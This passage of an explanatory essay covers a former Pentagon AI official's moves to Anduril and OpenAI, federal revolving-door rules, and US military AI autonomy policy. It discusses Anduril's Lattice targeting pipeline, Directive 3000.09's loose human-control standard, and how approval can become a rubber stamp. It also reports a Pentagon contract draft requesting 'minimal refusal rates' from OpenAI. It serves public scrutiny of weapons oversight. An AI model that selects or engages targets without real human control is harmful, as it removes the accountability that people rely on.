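
A company that grows this quickly on public contracts also faces questions about favoritism. When CNBC asked Schimpf in October 2026 about Luckey's ties to the Trump administration, he replied, "We win based on the merits." Officials who go to work for companies that sell to their old offices raise similar suspicions.

Once federal officials start negotiating for a job, a criminal statute forbids them to take part in a contract or other specific matter that would directly affect the prospective employer's finances. Senior officials must also notify their ethics office in writing within three business days of starting to negotiate. If a bidder approaches an official about a job while the official is working on a competitive purchase, the official must report the contact and then either reject the job or withdraw from the purchase.

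Other rules apply after the official leaves:

- A former official may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract in which he or she took a substantial personal part. For contracts that were only under the official's authority during the last year of service, the ban lasts two years.
- Senior officials above a set salary may not contact their former office on a company's behalf to seek official action for one year.
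- A law passed in 2017 bars senior defense officials from lobbying the department for one or two years, depending on their rank.
- Officials who had certain leading roles in a contract worth more than $10 million may not take pay from that contractor for a year.

Most of these rules limit what former officials do, not where they work, and they don't stop the new employer from selling to the old office. Larson belonged to the Senior Executive Service, so the one-year ban on contacts probably applied to him until February 2025. The department confirmed his resignation in October 2023, more than three months before it took effect, but the date he began job talks with Anduril is not public. Neither Vincent's report of the resignation nor the later coverage of his appointments alleges a breach of the rules. Much of the later coverage consists of company announcements and official biographies,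 which would be unlikely to mention one.

The case for startups hiring former defense officials is that the officials know the users. An engineer who has never worked in a military headquarters may build something that nobody there can use, and a former official can point this out early. The case against is that officials may favor a company that could hire them later, or may get special treatment from old colleagues after they leave. Even if neither happens, rival bidders may suspect favoritism and stop competing. The smallest startups suffer most, since they can seldom afford to hire a senior official.

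OpenAI's hiring of Dan Driscoll has revived this argument. Driscoll resigned as Army secretary in September 2026, and on November 2 OpenAI named him senior counselor for national security modernization. OpenAI said he would help its teams understand the needs of security institutions and focus on work with American allies. Gwanhoo Lee of American University saw the hire as part of a trend of hiring important officials to strengthen the company's business with government, and thought the role could raise conflict-of-interest concerns (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Driscoll had pressed the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, a policy that benefits companies like OpenAI. That is a reason for scrutiny, but not evidence that he made the policy with a job in mind.

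Lee's concern fits Larson's return to Anduril better than his move to OpenAI, though Lee was not talking about Larson. Larson was back at Anduril within ten weeks of leaving the Pentagon, about as quickly as Driscoll found his new post, although Larson had held a much less senior position. Anduril had employed him before, which makes his return easier to explain, but an official who hopes to go back to an old employer has a reason to stay on good terms with it while in office. Larson had been out of government for 17 months when he joined OpenAI, longer than the one-year ban on contacts.

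## Autonomy, generative AI and human control

Larson has worked for companies that sell three different kinds of military AI. Palantir's software sorts information for a person, OpenAI's models produce text on request, and Anduril makes machines and software that the military can use to build autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. A bad summary of a report and a missile fired at the wrong ship call for very different safeguards, but public debate often treats the three kinds of AI as one.

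### Maven and Task Force Lima

Project Maven sorts information. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Maven's software was meant to find what they missed. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines about 179 data feeds on a digital map and helps officers move from a point on that map to a target.

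Sorting can therefore speed up killing without any autonomous weapon. Manson said that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and that Maven played a part. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, though many teams worked in parallel and had probably chosen some targets beforehand. Generative AI was by then part of the process that Maven began. According to Manson, Anthropic's language model Claude sped up the steps leading to a decision, though it did not find the targets.

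Task Force Lima dealt with generative AI at a much earlier stage. The deputy secretary of defense created it on August 10, 2023, through the memo *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which made Larson's directorate its chair. The task force was to speed up promising projects, connect scattered research teams, evaluate products, train staff, and coordinate with industry and other governments. It could recommend policy but not set it.

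Larson was talking about the department's "workflows" when he contrasted "enormous risks" with unproved benefits at Google Cloud Next a few weeks later, according to DefenseScoop. The founding memo does not mention weapons either, so his caution about language models cannot be compared directly with what Anduril's leaders have said about drones and missiles. Larson made no known public remarks on autonomous weapons during his years at Anduril.

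### How Lattice works

Lattice, Anduril's software, is harder to classify because it can sort information for a person or direct a weapon. It works against drones in four steps. The table combines the description in Singsit (2025), *Anduril’s Lattice chosen as US Army’s counter‑UAS fire control platform*, with what Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, said in January 2025 (George and Schimpf). The last column shows where a person could step in, but the military decides which of these checks to use.

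| Step | What the software does | Where a person could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Combines data from radars, cameras and other sensors into one picture | Choose the area to watch |
| Classify | Works out which objects are threats and leaves out irrelevant data | Check an object on camera and correct its label |
| Assign | Suggests which weapon should deal with which target, and in what order | Pick another option or reject them all |
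| Engage | Passes the order to the weapon | Approve the shot in advance, or stop a weapon that fires by itself |

Schimpf said this work often takes three people today: one at the radar, one at the camera and one at the trigger. They may have only minutes before the drones strike. He wanted software to suggest a response and then carry it out automatically.

Lattice helps run a semi-autonomous weapon if a person must select each target, but it is part of an autonomous weapon if it can select a target and fire unless somebody stops it. A change in settings could move the same equipment from one category to the other. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that regulators should treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right, and Lattice would be an obvious candidate.

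Anduril brought generative AI into this work in December 2024, when it announced a partnership with OpenAI on air defense. Schimpf said the partnership would help operators make "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations", according to ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would help protect American military personnel. Larson was at Anduril at the time, but there is no public evidence that he worked on the deal. In January 2025, the company announced his job overseeing partnerships.

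### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the update, told reporters it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

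Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a selection. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, even if an operator is watching and can override it.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

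Two exemptions from the senior review are important for Anduril. One covers semi-autonomous weapons. The other covers supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. A Lattice system that shot down drones around a base would probably qualify for the second exemption, even if it fired without waiting for human approval.

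The directive also gives the CDAO a seat on the working group that supports the reviews. Larson may have dealt with the reviews while he was at the CDAO, but he is not known to have spoken about them.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is true only in the sense that a person activates the weapon and answers for its use, because the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that choose and attack targets with no further human input.

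The January 2023 text stayed in force throughout 2025. Congress then added a section on the notification of waivers to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on September 3, and no revised text appears to have been made public by early December.

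### Anduril's argument for autonomy

Schimpf made the company's case in a statement to the Senate in December 2023 and in the January 2025 interview. He argued that one operator must be able to direct many machines, that the military can use autonomy within existing law and command responsibility, and that restraint by democracies would not constrain their rivals.

A person with a joystick still flies each Predator drone, which limits how many the military can use and leaves the drone dependent on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Schimpf wanted an operator to be able to tell a team of drones to search an area for ships and let them plan their own routes, closing the gaps if some were lost. His colleague Brose complained of "way too many people inside of way too many loops" and said that this would not work against a country with four times America's population. Defense One's *New Software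 Aims to Allow Fewer Troops to Manage More Drones* describes the version of Lattice for teams of drones that Anduril was introducing when Brose spoke.

The technology may not yet meet the need. A drone that can find its own way to the right area must still recognize its target. Manson said that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the American drones she investigated. After engineers fed the software large amounts of data on Chinese vessels, it could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. Late delivery, rivalry between offices and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone also held the work back.

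Schimpf said that a commander who employs a weapon is accountable for its effects and should remain so. "Nobody is talking about having full-blown AI deciding who lives and dies," he said. In his example of an attack on an airfield, the drones find threats and a person decides whether to engage. But he also said he did not want to design anything that would rule out more advanced autonomy later, and that how far to go was a matter of policy.

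This part of the argument conflicts with the first. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each needs one decision a minute, the operator has three seconds per decision, and approval becomes a formality. A commander can then be fully accountable for a decision that nobody really made. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" because a person with less time "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function". That rule would limit the operator to 12 decisions a minute, and five seconds is still very little time to notice a mistake.

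In *We Shot the Wrong People*, former Army Ranger Ramos (2026) concludes that software may inform decisions to fire in close ground combat but must not make them, because a figure in a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He draws on his experience leading a platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorized them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The example partly weakens his case, since human judgment failed that day, and he accepts that software able to flag contradictions might have helped.

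Pentagon planners seem to make a similar distinction. Manson said they would accept more risk in the western Pacific than on land, reasoning that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone. She reports that the military has been developing an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and a jet ski-based weapon called Whiplash for fighting at sea. Shooting down drones is even easier to justify, because the targets are machines and defenders who hesitate may be killed.

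The last premise, about rivals, is probably correct as a prediction. The White House memorandum also states that America's competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. But the United States wouldn't necessarily gain by dropping its own safeguards. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued in a letter to the defense secretary that hastily fielded weapons could hit American troops, allied forces or local civilians. After such an incident, a host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces, and an enemy who knew this might try to cause one deliberately. These risks would make testing and human control worth having whatever China did.

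Schimpf also expected autonomy to deter attacks, because a country that puts fewer of its own troops in danger faces less political risk when it fights. This may well help a country under threat, such as Taiwan, but the lower political risk would also make it easier for a government to start a war.

### Test results and failures

The best published result for Lattice comes from an Army competition to choose software for aiming and firing at drones. The Army ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit and announced Anduril as the winner in October 2025, according to Ames (2025), *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*. During a seven-day event at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, Lattice connected within hours to a sensor and a weapon that Anduril had not known about in advance. It then made four successful live-fire interceptions in four attempts,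 as Singsit reports.

The quick connection was arguably the more impressive result. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the service could not wait a year to add each new sensor or weapon. Four interceptions are too few to establish reliability. A system that hit its target half the time would hit four out of four in about one of every 16 four-shot trials, and one that hit 80 percent of the time would do so in about two of every five. Ames and Singsit give no figures for how many drones attacked at once or how heavily the testers jammed the system, and they do not say whether a person approved each shot.

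Anduril's drones have a more mixed record. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people, including former employees, military officials and people working with drones in Ukraine, and found a gap between the company's claims of battlefield readiness and the performance of some of its drones. According to Albergotti, Reuters described their effect in Ukraine as "limited". Schimpf defended failures in testing as trial and error, replied that "this is what happens when you disrupt an industry" and compared Anduril's treatment with that of SpaceX.

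The bad news could be true even if competitors spread it, as they may well have, and former employees and drone specialists in Ukraine are not obviously competitors. Failure in Ukraine is more serious than failure in a test because a war with heavy jamming is close to the conditions for which Schimpf says the military needs autonomy. These reports are about drones, so they do not contradict the Yuma result, which was for software that shoots drones down.

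### Who sets the limits

Schimpf said he expected Anduril to work out the limits of autonomy with the military, a year before the department began to demand the same attitude from AI laboratories. In January 2026 it ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) recounts that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, and that the department retaliated in February and March. The department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

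Google and OpenAI reached agreements. Both told Axios that they shared the same red lines against using AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But a Google spokesperson said the company opposed autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight", which is close to the directive's standard and about as vague. Google accepted all lawful uses and agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its own safety settings. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Google could not veto any use.

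OpenAI's red line also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the term as having no settled meaning. OpenAI partnered with Anduril on counter-drone work, and a counter-drone system that fires by itself under supervision is an autonomous weapon under the directive. The partnership is consistent with the red line if a person selects the targets, or if OpenAI's definition leaves out defense against drones.

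A disputed contract has raised further doubts about how much discretion OpenAI kept. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, which Biddle obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, that requested a model with "minimal refusal rates". The document expanded a two-year prototype deal worth up to $200 million. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same contract number. OpenAI replied that it "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that the document containing the phrase was an early draft whose wording it had rejected.

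A government lawyer first told Biddle that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. Biddle had asked for final contracts only, and nothing in the files was marked as a draft. It remains unclear which version the two sides signed, but OpenAI's account confirms that the department asked for the clause. A model with a low refusal rate has uses other than autonomous weapons. For example, an analyst studying enemy missiles needs a model that will discuss them. Larson headed OpenAI's government business at the time, but that is not evidence that he took part in the contract.

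The June 2026 memorandum tries to settle the matter in the government's favor by directing agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets it as ending contracts with AI companies that want to limit the government's use of their products. The text is somewhat narrower, ordering termination for companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated" conduct contrary to the policy and allowing exceptions of up to a year.

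The government has a good argument. Commanders should not have to wonder whether a supplier will switch off their software during a battle, and voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit because the law contains few specific rules on autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite its own directive.

Congress could set firmer rules. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill in June that would write the directive's review process into law and require that operators be able to intervene, that they have manual control if a system fails, and that records be kept of how weapons select targets. It would also ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it relies for testing on an office whose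 budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. As of October, the full Senate had not passed the bill.

Meanwhile, the department is reorganizing around these weapons. It wants to bring its scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would begin operating by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December. According to their memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.
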